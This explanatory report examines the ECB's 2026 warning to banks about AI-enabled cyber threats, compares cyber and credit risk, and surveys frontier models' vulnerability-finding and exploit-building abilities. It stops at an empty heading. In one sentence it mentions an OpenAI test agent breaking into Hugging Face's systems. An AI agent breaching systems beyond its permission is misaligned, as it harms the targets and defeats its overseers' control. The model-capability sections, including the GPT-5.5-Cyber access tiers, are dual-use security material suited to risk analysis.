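# The European Central Bank's 2026 warning to banks about AI-driven cyber risk

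## How are euro-area banks supervised, and what do the technical terms mean?

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the euro area and supervises its largest banks. In July 2026 it warned those banks that new artificial intelligence (AI) models were making cyberattacks faster and more numerous, and asked each bank for a plan of action by 31 October. In August, the press summed up the warning as saying that AI-driven cyber risk had replaced credit losses as the greatest threat to banks.

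### Who supervises whom

ECB Banking Supervision works separately from the part of the ECB that decides monetary policy. It has supervised the largest banks directly since 4 November 2014, as the law firm CMS notes in *The supervision of financial institutions in the EU*. National authorities supervised them before then. Its Supervisory Board prepares complete draft decisions, which are adopted unless the Governing Council, the ECB's highest decision-making body, objects. Claudia Buch, who chairs the Supervisory Board, signed the July letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026).

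The legal name for a bank under the ECB's direct supervision is a "significant institution". Banco de España's *The banks supervised by the ECB under the SSM* gives the main criteria, any one of which is enough. A bank qualifies if it has total assets above €30 billion, has assets of at least €5 billion that exceed 20% of its home country's yearly output, is one of the three most significant banks in that country, or has a large cross-border business. A bank with €6 billion of assets can therefore be significant in a country whose output is €25 billion, though it would be a small bank in Germany. The ECB's *List of supervised banks* contained 110 significant institutions in July 2026. In March 2023, when there were 111, they held almost 82% of banking assets in the participating countries, according to the ECB's *Single Supervisory Mechanism*.

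Each significant institution has its own Joint Supervisory Team (JST), made up of staff from the ECB and from the national supervisors of the countries where the bank operates. The JST carries out the yearly examination, plans inspections and follows up on their findings. According to the ECB's *Joint Supervisory Teams*, the coordinator who leads the team generally comes from a different country than the bank and serves for three to five years, and the other members rotate too. The banks had to send their action plans to these teams.

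National authorities, such as BaFin in Germany, supervise smaller banks. The ECB checks that these authorities apply the same standards, and it alone grants banking licences to both small and large banks. In exceptional cases, it can take over the supervision of a small bank, according to its *Organisation of supervision and oversight for less significant institutions*. Buch's letter went only to the chief executives of significant institutions, not to those of smaller banks.

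Since 2011, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) has monitored risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, including insurers and markets as well as banks. It is easy to confuse with the ECB because it is also based in Frankfurt, the ECB houses its secretariat, and the ECB's president chairs it, but it does not supervise banks. When the ESRB sees a serious risk, it can issue a warning or recommend a remedy, and it then monitors what the recipients do. It describes these as "soft powers". Its recommendations work on the principle of "act or explain", according to Banco de España's *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)*. An authority that does not follow a recommendation has to give its reasons, but the ESRB cannot compel it to comply.

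The ESRB's board adopted a warning on 25 June, and the ESRB published it on the day Buch's letter went out. The *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) defines "frontier AI models" as advanced general-purpose models that can materially affect cyberattack or cyberdefence. It covers what these models could do to the system that connects the banks, while the ECB's letter sets out how each bank should respond to them.

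### SREP and DORA

Every year the JST puts its bank through the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), the core of the ECB's supervision of significant institutions. The ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2025* (2025) divides the examination into four parts: the business model, internal governance and risk management, risks to capital, and risks to liquidity, meaning the bank's ability to pay what it owes when it falls due. Supervisors score each part from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). A formula first scores the size of a risk from the bank's regular reports, and supervisors can adjust that score within a fixed range if they document why. They also score the bank's controls, which can improve or worsen the result for a large exposure. The ECB then tells the bank how much capital to hold above the legal minimum and which weaknesses to repair. It can also limit a line of business, restrict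 dividends or demand more frequent reports. The 2025 examination relied mainly on figures from the end of 2024 and set requirements for 2026. Supervisors also take account of later information, so a threat that emerges in the middle of a year is more likely to affect the assessment through their judgement than through the formula.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU regulation of December 2022 that has applied since 17 January 2025. It deals with information and communication technology (ICT) at banks, insurers and other financial firms. Linklaters (2026), a law firm, outlines the main duties. A bank needs a board-approved framework for managing ICT risk that enables it to detect threats and respond to incidents. Its contracts with technology suppliers must contain certain terms, and it must test how well its systems withstand and recover from disruption. The rules on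 suppliers matter because banks buy much of their software and computing power from outside companies, or third-party providers. Under DORA, the European Supervisory Authorities, which are the EU's agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, directly oversee the providers that EU authorities have designated as critical. Buch based the July request on duties that banks already had under DORA.

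### Three kinds of risk, and what absorbs the losses

Credit risk is the risk that borrowers do not repay. Loans are the largest source of it for most banks, but it also arises when a bank buys bonds, gives guarantees or trades with another bank that may fail to deliver what it owes.

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The ECB follows an international classification with seven types of event, including internal fraud, external fraud, damage to buildings and equipment, and system failures. Cyber risk is a form of operational risk and falls mostly under ICT risk. Supervisors ask whether outsiders could read confidential data, whether someone could corrupt data or systems, and whether systems could become unavailable. They also ask whether the bank can change its technology in reasonable time and at reasonable cost when circumstances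 change. The time a bank needs to change its systems also limits how quickly it can repair them.

In SREP, credit risk and operational risk both fall under risks to capital. Supervisors score each separately, then take a weighted average of these scores and those for other risks.

Banks absorb losses on loans with provisions and capital. For example, a bank that has lent €1,010 million might expect from experience that €10 million will never be repaid. It deducts that €10 million from its profits now, before anyone has defaulted. This deduction is called a provision, and it reduces the value of the loans on the bank's books to €1,000 million. If depositors and other creditors have supplied €920 million of the bank's funding, the remaining €80 million belongs to the owners and is the bank's capital. Capital is the amount by which the value of what the bank owns exceeds what it owes, not cash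 held in a vault.

Suppose loans worth €15 million now go bad. The provision covers the first €10 million. The other €5 million comes out of the year's profit or, if there is none, out of capital, which falls to €75 million. Without any profit, the bank could lose €90 million in total on its loans before its debts exceeded its assets. Depositors would lose nothing up to that point, which is why supervisors care so much about capital.

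The rules express capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. The legal minimum, known as Pillar 1, is 8%. Each bank must also meet its own additional requirement from SREP (Pillar 2) and several buffers. Above these, the ECB sets a further margin as guidance, which is not binding. Part of a bank's capital must be Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), the highest-quality kind, which consists mainly of shareholders' money and retained profits. For 2026 the ECB (2025) put the overall CET1 requirement, including guidance, at 11.2%. Banks held 16.1% in the second quarter of 2025, nearly five percentage points more, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues results of 2025 SREP and supervisory priorities for 2026-28*. On 19 November the ECB (2026) kept capital requirements broadly stable for 2027, so its July warning about cyberattacks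 had not led to a marked general increase.

Provisions help much less against cyberattacks. A bank can estimate from past defaults how many borrowers will default, and accounting rules require it to set aside provisions for those losses in advance. They do not allow a provision for an attack that has not happened, so the cost of an attack directly reduces profit and then capital. Capital can absorb the cost of stolen money, repairs and compensation, but it cannot recover customer records that an attacker has destroyed, and a bank with ample capital may still be unable to make a payment. Supervisors therefore also look at operational resilience, a bank's ability to keep its critical operations going through a disruption.

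Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer move payments, lend and hold savings safely. Heavy credit losses or a day without online banking at one bank may hurt only its owners and customers. The problem becomes systemic if, for example, the same fault stops many banks at once, or one bank's failure makes depositors doubt the others. No single bank's SREP score measures systemic risk, because it depends on the connections between banks and on the suppliers they share.

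### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a weakness in software or its set-up that an attacker could use. Suppose forty banks use the same program to receive payment files from their business customers over the internet. Its maker wrote the login routine years ago and left a mistake in it. If someone enters a user name of more than 255 characters, the routine stops before the password check and lets them in. All forty banks have had this vulnerability since they installed the program, but it has done no harm because nobody has noticed it.

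On 1 March a security researcher finds the vulnerability. It is then a zero-day, meaning that the maker does not know about it and no patch exists. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix it. The researcher reports it to the maker privately, because a public description would help attackers before anyone could defend against them. Software makers are often given a standard period, usually 90 days according to the ESRB, to fix a vulnerability before it is disclosed.

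The maker's programmers fix the login routine so that it rejects names that are too long. On 1 May they release the fix as a patch, an update that removes the vulnerability, and urge customers in a short notice to install it.

Each bank now has to find out whether it runs the program and on which machines, which is difficult in a company with thousands of systems. It then has to decide how urgent this patch is compared with the others waiting. A program that anyone on the internet can reach comes near the top of the list. A careful bank first tests the patch on a copy of its systems, because an update that disrupts the link between the program and the payment system could halt payments just as an attack could. In the example, testing takes two weeks, and the bank installs the patch on the weekend of 16 May. This removes the vulnerability from that bank's systems, but other banks that run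 the program remain vulnerable until they install the patch too.

If a third-party provider runs a program on a bank's behalf, the provider has to install any patch, and the bank depends on the speed its contract guarantees. If the bank uses a version that the maker no longer supports, the maker will not issue a patch, and the bank must replace the program or protect it in another way, such as disconnecting it from the internet.

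An exploit is a tool or technique that uses a vulnerability to get into a system or disrupt it. In this example, the attacker would need only a few lines of code that send a 256-character user name. "Weaponisation" means adapting an exploit so that it works systematically or at scale, in this case by making the code search the internet for all forty banks and try each in turn. Once inside, the attacker might copy the payment files, alter the account numbers in them, or encrypt the files and demand a ransom.

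If the attacker had found the mistake before the researcher did, the banks would have faced a zero-day attack with no patch to install. They would have had to rely on noticing strange logins or on barriers further inside their networks. An attacker who knows nothing until 1 May still has a chance, because a skilled person can compare the program before and after the patch, see which lines changed and work out what was wrong with them. The attacker then has about two weeks to produce a working exploit before the bank finishes testing the patch. According to the ESRB, human experts used to need days or weeks to craft a weaponised exploit, but frontier AI models can now do it in minutes or hours.

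## Has AI-driven cyber risk overtaken credit losses as the largest threat to banks?

AI-driven cyber risk has probably not overtaken credit losses as the largest threat to banks, measured by the money they lose in an ordinary year. Banks' chief risk officers expect cyber risk to demand more of their attention than credit risk, but they already expected this several years before the ECB's warning. The ECB did not rank cyber risk above credit risk in its July letter, and its supervisory priorities of November 2026 still begin with financial resilience, which includes sound lending.

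### Where the claim came from

On 5 August 2026, the Swedish business site Realtid published *Nya hotet mot bankerna stavas AI och inte kredit* (roughly, "The new threat to banks is AI, not credit"), in which Colliander (2026) wrote that credit losses were no longer the banking sector's greatest threat. The summary that search engines and social networks can display with the article attributes this view to the ECB, saying that the ECB "sounds the alarm" as AI-driven cyber risk replaces credit losses.

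The body of the article names the ECB as the sender of the July letter, but at the very end it attributes the comparison with credit risk to the Spanish newspaper El Confidencial, which had reported that bankers were more worried about cyber risks than credit risks in 2026. A report about bankers' worries was thus presented as an ECB finding about the relative size of the two threats.

Colliander does not say how many bankers there were or what question they answered, so readers cannot tell whether El Confidencial was describing a survey or a few conversations. The description would fit a yearly survey of risk officers by the consultancy EY and the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a trade association of financial firms, but Colliander does not mention it.

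The article's other evidence concerns cyber risk alone. The ESRB had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk. An AI agent that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Spain's former savings banks had hired the consultancy KPMG to prepare a plan against threats like Mythos, a model the AI company Anthropic had released to a limited group in April. These are good reasons to think that cyber risk has grown, but we can't tell whether it has outgrown credit risk without also knowing what is happening to loans.

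In the ECB's letter, Buch warned that AI is making cyber risk greater than it was, but she did not compare it with credit losses. She wrote that the new AI models "do not introduce entirely new risks" but "significantly amplify the speed and scale" at which existing ones materialise. She also described the change as long-term and not limited to one particular tool.

The letter comes closest to discussing credit at the end of its first annex. Buch suggests there that banks consider whether their general risk limits still suit the new circumstances, including their "origination policies", or rules for granting new loans. She does not explain the connection, but attacks on borrowers could be one. If ransomware closes a furniture maker's factory for two months, the company may miss its loan payments, and its bank will record a credit loss even though nobody attacked the bank. Some of the damage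 from cyberattacks therefore ends up in the credit figures, so comparing the two categories is less clear-cut than the headline suggests.

### How banks and authorities rank the risks

EY/IIF's *Shifting priorities* (2026) is the best-documented support for the bankers' half of the claim. EY and the IIF asked chief risk officers which five risks would require most of their attention over the next 12 months. Of those officers, 86% chose cybersecurity and technology risk, 62% credit risk, 59% digital fraud, 43% financial crime and 41% data risk. Only 13% chose market risk, the risk of losses from changes in prices. The survey covered 101 banks in 31 countries, according to CeFPro Connect, a publication for risk managers.

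EY and the IIF published these results in February, before Anthropic released Mythos and more than four months before Buch's letter. Cyber risk had also ranked first in the previous survey, at 75%, for the third year in a row, according to Outsourcing Today's *Latest EY and IIF survey reveals cybersecurity as top risk*. Finextra's *Cybersecurity remains number one risk for global banks* reported that it also ranked first in the survey before that, which covered 85 banks in 30 countries.

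The change from a year earlier was in credit risk, which EY/IIF found had climbed well up the ranking. They described financial risks as back at the top after several years outside the top ten, and attributed the return to economic volatility and the growth of private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and other non-banks make directly to companies. EY's press release, *Banks race to adapt as traditional risks rebound and new threats accelerate* (2026), presented the return of credit risk as a main finding. So the risk officers did put cyber risk first in 2026, but the survey is poor evidence that it had just displaced credit risk, which was rising.

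The survey also measures attention, and a risk can take up much of a manager's time without costing the bank much money. Banks have had credit departments, loan records and established models for decades. A risk officer may spend less time on a large risk that these handle well than on a smaller one that changes every month. The percentages also do not show how officers ranked their five choices, so an officer who considered credit risk the most important counts the same as one who added it last. The top category is broad and includes risks from designing and introducing digital systems, so a bank worried about a botched software replacement would choose it even if it did not fear hackers.

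The worldwide figures may also be a poor guide to the euro area. EY reported that geopolitical tension dominated the agenda in Europe and the Middle East, while worries about credit were intensifying in North America. However, 68% of the risk officers surveyed worldwide expected geopolitical risk to affect their banks by increasing cyber threats.

The *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026) from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking agency, is a closer source for European banks. In March 2026 the EBA received answers from 85 banks, most of them in the EU but some in Norway and Iceland. It asked them to name the main drivers of operational risk, so a bank that answered "cyberattacks" was ranking them against other operational problems, such as fraud. The EBA asked separately which loan portfolios banks expected to deteriorate and how much they expected bad loans to cost in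 the current year. It did not ask them to weigh cyber risk against credit risk.

The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), published on 19 November, guides the work of the Joint Supervisory Teams over the next three years. According to the ECB's *Priorities & risks*, Priority 1 is to strengthen banks' financial resilience to geopolitical risks and economic shocks. It includes sound credit standards, adequate capital, and the management of climate risks. Priority 2 is operational resilience and technology, including growing cyber threats. The order was the same a year earlier in the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025), before Mythos was public.

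These numbers are weak evidence of a ranking. The ECB presents both priorities as areas for work and does not say that the risks under Priority 1 are larger. It was also paying attention to technology, and supervisors had found cyber or technology deficiencies at 92% of banks, as Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. Still, if the ECB had concluded in July that cyber risk had replaced credit losses as the greatest threat, its November priorities would have been the natural place to say so, and it kept the old order.

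One day after the ECB published them, its president, Christine Lagarde, came much closer to the August claim. She told the Frankfurt European Banking Congress on 20 November that the worry keeping her awake was "AI applied together with cyber threat". EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026), which credits Reuters for the quote, described this as her biggest immediate concern for global finance. Lagarde added that attackers were anonymous and hard to trace, and that "toxic states" might be financing some of them.

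Realtid published its claim 15 weeks before Lagarde's remark, so the remark cannot be its source. Nor does the remark, as reported, establish that the claim is right. Lagarde was naming an immediate worry, not comparing expected losses. A person can reasonably worry more about an attack that could come tonight than about loans that will probably cost more over the year. She was also speaking about the global financial system, not about what an individual euro-area bank could lose.

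ECB Banking Supervision had a different emphasis that month. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) was prepared for Buch's meeting on 9 November with the Eurogroup, the finance ministers of the euro area. Its risk outlook covers geopolitical conflict, public debt, rising corporate insolvencies and loans that may deteriorate. Frontier AI models and cyberattacks come later, under digitalisation. In *EU/EEA banks continue to display resilience amid sovereign debt pressures* (2026), which announced its autumn assessment, the EBA named both borrowers' weaknesses and rising cyber threats without ranking them.

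### What banks lose on loans and to attackers

European banks' bad loans were near historic lows in 2026, at 1.82% of lending, according to GRC Report's *Europe's Banks Face a New Risk Map* (2026). EBA figures in GRC Report's *Strong Capital, New Pressures as European Banks Navigate Geopolitical Uncertainty* put the total at €370 billion. A loan is classed as bad, or non-performing, when the borrower is more than 90 days late with a significant payment or seems unlikely to repay in full.

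The €370 billion is the total of bad loans on the banks' books, some of them several years old, not a yearly loss. Banks have already made provisions for part of it and will recover another part by selling houses, machinery and other collateral. The yearly expense is the new provisions that banks add. Dividing that expense by the value of all their loans gives the cost of risk, the usual measure for comparing credit losses between banks and years.

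If €370 billion of bad loans is 1.8% of lending, total lending is a little over €20 trillion. Each tenth of a percentage point in the cost of risk then amounts to about €20 billion a year. For cyberattacks to cost that much, banks would have to suffer 200 a year at €100 million each, or 2,000 at €10 million.

Data on the cost of attacks are much poorer. The EBA asked banks how many cyberattacks had caused, or could have caused, a major technology incident in the second half of 2025, and how many had succeeded, but not how much money the attacks had lost them. It also asked what banks had paid over three years in compensation, redress and litigation, but such payments can also arise from mis-sold products and other misconduct unrelated to hacking. The yearly cost of cyberattacks therefore cannot be calculated from these answers.

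Some indirect evidence suggests that the total is far below €20 billion. An expense of that size would visibly reduce banks' profits, but the EBA's *EU/EEA banks remain resilient amid rising geopolitical, market and technological risks* (2026) reported sustained profitability in June. Particular banks may still have had large losses, or recorded losses under other headings, but it is unlikely that attacks were costing the industry as much as bad loans were.

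Credit losses could also rise from their low level. The EBA's *Risk Assessment Report* (2026) identified weaknesses in loans to small and medium-sized companies, consumer credit and commercial property, with wide differences between countries. In November, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) still called banks' asset quality sound, with some variation between countries and sectors. The ECB warned the Eurogroup that month that corporate insolvencies were rising, and that pressure on companies exposed to high energy prices and fragile supply chains could make more loans go bad.

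When nearly all borrowers repay their loans, another risk can top a survey of bankers' fears without having grown. AI has made cyberattacks more dangerous, but an unusually good period for lending also makes credit risk look smaller by comparison.

### Why credit losses are easier to predict

Banks calculate the credit losses they expect by multiplying three quantities:

**Expected credit loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default**

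The probability of default is the chance that a borrower stops paying within a given period. Exposure at default is the amount the borrower will owe at that point. Loss given default is the share of that amount the bank fails to recover after selling any collateral.

Suppose the bank from the earlier example has lent its €1,010 million to 10,000 small businesses, €101,000 to each. According to its records, about 2% of such borrowers default in a year, and it loses half of what they owe. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × €1,010 million, or €10.1 million, close to the €10 million it set aside.

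The estimate is fairly reliable because the bank has so many borrowers. It expects 200 defaults. If each business succeeds or fails independently of the others, the actual number will be between about 172 and 228 in 19 years out of 20, and the loss between €8.7 million and €11.5 million. In a recession, though, many businesses suffer at once, and the default rate might be 6%. But banks have records of how many customers defaulted in several past European recessions.

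Accounting rules also make banks provide for losses before a borrower misses a payment. For a healthy loan, the bank provides for the losses it expects from defaults in the next 12 months. If the risk of default has risen significantly since the bank made the loan, the bank moves it to "Stage 2" and provides for expected losses from defaults over the loan's whole remaining life. A €1 million loan might have a 2% probability of default over the next year, an 8% probability over its remaining life, and a loss given default of 50%. Moving it to Stage 2 would raise the provision from €10,000 to €40,000. The share of Stage 2 loans is therefore an early sign of credit losses, and it fell from 9.3% to 9.1% in the quarter that GRC Report described.

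The corresponding formula for cyberattacks looks just as simple:

**Expected cyber loss = frequency × severity**

Frequency is the number of incidents a bank expects in a year, and severity is their average cost. It is best to calculate losses from small and large incidents separately and add them. Suppose the same bank has four minor incidents a year at €100,000 each, or €0.4 million in total. It also believes a major attack would cost €30 million and happen once in 50 years, which adds €0.6 million a year. The total is €1 million a year, a tenth of its expected credit loss.

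The bank knows the cost of minor incidents from experience. The "once in 50 years" is much closer to a guess, and the bank's own history can hardly correct it:

| Assumed frequency of a major attack | Expected cyber loss per year | Chance of ten years without a major attack |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | €0.7 million | 90% |
| Once in 50 years | €1.0 million | 82% |
| Once in 20 years | €1.9 million | 60% |

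Ten quiet years are the most likely outcome in every row, so a bank that has had ten quiet years can't tell whether its expected loss is €0.7 million a year or almost three times as much.

Banks could pool their records to estimate how often major attacks occur. Over ten years, 110 banks would experience about 11 major attacks if each had one per century, and about 55 if each had one every 20 years, so the two rates would be easy to tell apart. Pooling would help a good deal, but when many banks use the same supplier, one attack can hit dozens of them together, so the records of 110 banks provide less evidence than 110 independent records would. The records also come from a time before attackers had the newest AI models. Buch expects technology incidents to become more likely, and if she is right, an average over the past ten years would understate their future frequency. According to EconoTimes'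 account of the ECB's *Financial Stability Review*, publicly disclosed attacks had already increased considerably in recent years, though not all attacks are disclosed.

Severity is even harder to estimate, because a few extreme events can account for most of the total loss. Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution. In a simple version for attacks that cost at least €1 million, the chance that an attack costs more than *x* million euros is (1/*x*)^α, where a smaller α means that extreme losses are more common. If α is greater than 1, the average cost in millions of euros is α/(α − 1), which is €3 million when α is 1.5 and €11 million when α is 1.1.

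An analyst with records of 50 attacks would struggle to tell which of these values is right, because the answer depends largely on the rarest and most expensive attacks. The chance that a given attack costs more than €100 million is 0.1% if α is 1.5 and about 0.6% if α is 1.1. The chance that the records contain no attack that large is 95% in the first case and 73% in the second. So the analyst has probably never seen the kind of attack that makes the average loss almost four times as high when α is 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and estimates of it will not converge as more records are added. Real losses do have an upper limit, since a bank cannot lose more than everything it has, but an analyst can still learn little about the worst losses from a short record of moderate ones.

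The claim that cyber losses are lower than credit losses on average rests on good credit data but poor cyber data. The gap is probably wide enough that the claim would hold in an ordinary year even if the cyber estimate were far off. The comparison is much less certain for extreme years.

### Are average losses the wrong measure?

Some would object that comparing banks' losses leaves out the main damage from a cyberattack. Suppose an attack stops a bank's payment system for three days. Its customers normally send €500 million a day, so €1.5 billion of payments arrive late. The bank sends them once the system works again, so the money is not lost. The bank spends €2 million on experts, overtime and compensation, so in its loss statistics the attack is no worse than 40 defaults among its small business borrowers.

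It was much worse for customers. Some companies could not pay wages or suppliers, and other banks were waiting for money they had counted on. To restart the payment system, the bank needed clean copies of its data, replacement systems and staff who had practised using them, and more capital would not have restarted it sooner.

Authorities have begun to treat AI-driven cyber risk as a concern for the whole financial system. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) predicted that several advanced AI tools would emerge and spread, increasing their systemic relevance. The ESRB wanted all its members to take account of how frontier models affect financial firms' ability to operate. Both concerns can be valid even if the average bank loses more money on loans than to hackers.

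The argument is right that loss statistics are incomplete. A bank's loss figures include only what the bank itself pays, but most of the harm from a stoppage may fall on others. The figures also don't record how long a stoppage lasts, which matters in payments because a week's delay could bankrupt a company with little cash, while an hour's delay is only a nuisance.

Comparing the worst imaginable cyberattack with the loan losses of a normal year is unfair, and does not show that cyber risk is the greater threat. Supervisors also look beyond average losses when they judge credit risk, which is why they require banks to hold capital on top of provisions.

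It is fairer to compare a bad year for loans with a bad year for cyberattacks. In a severe recession, 6% of the example bank's borrowers might default, and the bank might lose 60% of what they owe. Its credit loss would be €36.4 million, or €26.4 million after the €10 million provision. The major cyberattack would cost it €30 million, with no provision. Although expected losses differed by a factor of ten, the two bad years would do similar damage to the bank's €80 million of capital. These figures are invented, and other assumptions would make one loss or the other larger, but they show that a risk with low average losses can threaten a bank as much as one with high average losses.

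The size of each threat also depends on how many banks it hits at once. A recession weakens most banks together, and they may respond by lending less, which deepens the recession. An attack on one bank leaves the others able to lend and make payments, unless it spreads or hits a supplier they share. In its November review, the ECB saw this danger in the industry's dependence on a few technology providers, EconoTimes reported.

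Cyber attacks usually harm banks for less time than credit losses do. Loans made in a boom can burden banks for years, while a stopped payment system may be running again within days. But recovery could take far longer if attackers have destroyed or falsified ownership records. After an attack, capital helps a bank pay for the damage and makes it easier to persuade depositors to keep their money there.

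The argument about averages therefore shows that a bank needs more than capital against cyberattacks. Showing that cyberattacks are now the greatest threat would also require estimates of how likely a long stoppage at many banks is, and how much harm it would do compared with a severe recession. Past recessions provide a basis for estimating the risk from another one, but there is no comparable record of long stoppages at many banks.

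### Lending to AI companies

AI can also cause credit losses, because banks lend to companies that develop AI or build data centres, and those companies may fail to repay. The ECB used AnaCredit, its database of individual loans, to estimate this lending at about €62 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 1.2% of all the lending that euro-area banks had committed to companies.

The direct danger is modest. If AI companies collapsed, a tenth of this lending defaulted and banks recovered half of what those borrowers owed, the loss would be 0.1 × 0.5 × €62 billion, or €3.1 billion, across all euro area banks. For comparison, the ECB's percentage implies total corporate commitments of about €5.2 trillion.

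The ECB identified the companies by their industry codes, including those for data centres, semiconductors and software. The software codes can include firms that have little to do with AI. But the estimate leaves out data centres with a property code, which some have because their owners rent out buildings. It also excludes indirect lending, such as loans to a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own and finance one project.

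Those exclusions matter because so much AI construction depends on borrowed money. EconoTimes also reported on a 19 November paper by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which it said showed that US data-centre builders' investment was approaching the cash their businesses generated. The builders were relying more on debt, while chipmakers were funding their own expansion.

Lenders sometimes sell these loans. On the day it published Colliander's article, Realtid reported that a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley planned to sell $15 billion of debt tied to a Texas data centre leased by Anthropic. The banks intended to refinance the debt on the bond market because Wall Street lenders had become less willing to hold such debt. Such a sale moves the risk from the banks to investors, but some of those investors may have borrowed from banks.

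Euro-area banks could therefore lose money on AI without having lent to an AI company. In slides accompanying its spring assessment, the EBA (2026) described several ways trouble in private credit could reach banks. Banks lend to private credit funds, share borrowers with them and own similar assets, and loans that had moved to the funds could return to banks' books. The ECB considers euro-area institutions' exposure to private credit relatively small and concentrated among the largest institutions, but it told the Eurogroup that European banks would not be immune if these risks materialised.

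The size of such losses would depend on whether AI companies earn as much as their investors expect. In its *Financial Stability Review*, the ECB described those expectations as very ambitious and noted that AI companies were taking on more debt. It also pointed to circular financing, in which companies in the industry fund one another's purchases. For example, a chipmaker might invest in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The sales are real, but they make it hard for a bank to judge how much demand would remain if the investments stopped.

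## What can the new AI models do, and who can use them?

The newest AI models can find vulnerabilities that people overlooked for decades, write exploits for them, and take over a simulated company network without human help. At first their makers gave the most capable versions only to selected organisations, most of them American. By December 2026 the public could use models more capable than those of the spring, though with safeguards against misuse. Attackers were by then using cheaper models against real organisations. The authorities that reported those attacks did not say how many hit banks.

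### Claude Mythos

Buch wrote that the change was not limited to one tool, but The Next Web's *ECB tells Europe’s big banks to plan for AI cyber threats* linked her letter above all to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic announced the first version, Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic did not train specially to attack computers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described its skill at this as a by-product of general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently, and reported that the improvements that helped it repair vulnerabilities also helped it exploit them.

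Mythos found almost all of the vulnerabilities without human help after the initial request. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model, in a single paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Mythos read the code, identified places where it might fail and ran the program to check. To avoid wasted work, the researchers first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting mistake. Separate copies then searched different files, starting with the highest-rated, and a final copy discarded trivial reports.

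One was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines over a network. Anthropic ran the search 1,000 times for under $20,000 in total, which also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old mistake cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the $20,000 is a better guide to the price of such a search. Large banks and successful criminal gangs can easily afford that.

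Not every vulnerability that Mythos finds is useful to an attacker. It found a 16-year-old vulnerability, missed by automated tests and human reviewers, in FFmpeg, which many online services use to process video. Carlini and colleagues thought this vulnerability would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Mythos also found a vulnerability in a program of the kind cloud providers use to separate customers on shared machines, but could not build a working exploit for it.

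Anthropic therefore measured the ability to build exploits separately, using vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos succeeded 181 times and got partway another 29 times. Some of the 181 successes exploited the same vulnerability, and Firefox's maker had already patched all the vulnerabilities involved, so the result matters most to organisations that are slow to install patches. Anthropic also gave Mythos 21 patches for the core of Microsoft Windows, and the model used them to build eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

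In another experiment, Anthropic tested its models on about 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. It graded the worst failure a model could cause on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

By April, Carlini and colleagues had counted thousands of vulnerabilities that Mythos rated as high or critical in severity. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed with the model's rating exactly in 89% of them and to within one level in 98%. Anthropic sent the contractors the most severe cases first, so these figures may not hold for the rest. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities, and Anthropic kept the details of the others secret to avoid helping attackers. For some, it published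 a digital fingerprint of the report so that readers can later confirm that Anthropic already had it in April.

The model also helps people who could not have built an exploit themselves. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos in the evening to find a way to run code on someone else's machine, and had a working exploit the next morning.

### GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, about two weeks after its general-purpose model GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained the preview mainly to refuse fewer security requests and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

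OpenAI illustrated how access to its models differs with a vulnerability in web software that had been public since December 2025. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered to help detect the problem instead. The same model wrote the exploit for security staff whom OpenAI had vetted, along with a test system to try it on, but it would not attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber also attacked a live address. Companies need this capability for penetration testing, in which they hire specialists to break into the companies' own systems. A model can't easily distinguish such a specialist from a criminal who makes the same request, so OpenAI checks who its customers are and which systems they have permission to attack.

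The full version, which OpenAI announced on 22 June in *Daybreak* (2026), was more capable as well as more permissive. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that on CyberGym, in which models try to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real programs, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, Mythos 5 (the successor to Mythos Preview) 83.8% and GPT-5.5 81.8%. It also reports a larger gain over GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, a test of building exploits, where GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 about 26%.

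Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts the argument of sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, namely that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair objection to the idea that Mythos was unique, but it gives banks little reassurance, because it means that two companies had reached this level within weeks of each other and one of them had put its model on general release.

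### Tests on simulated networks

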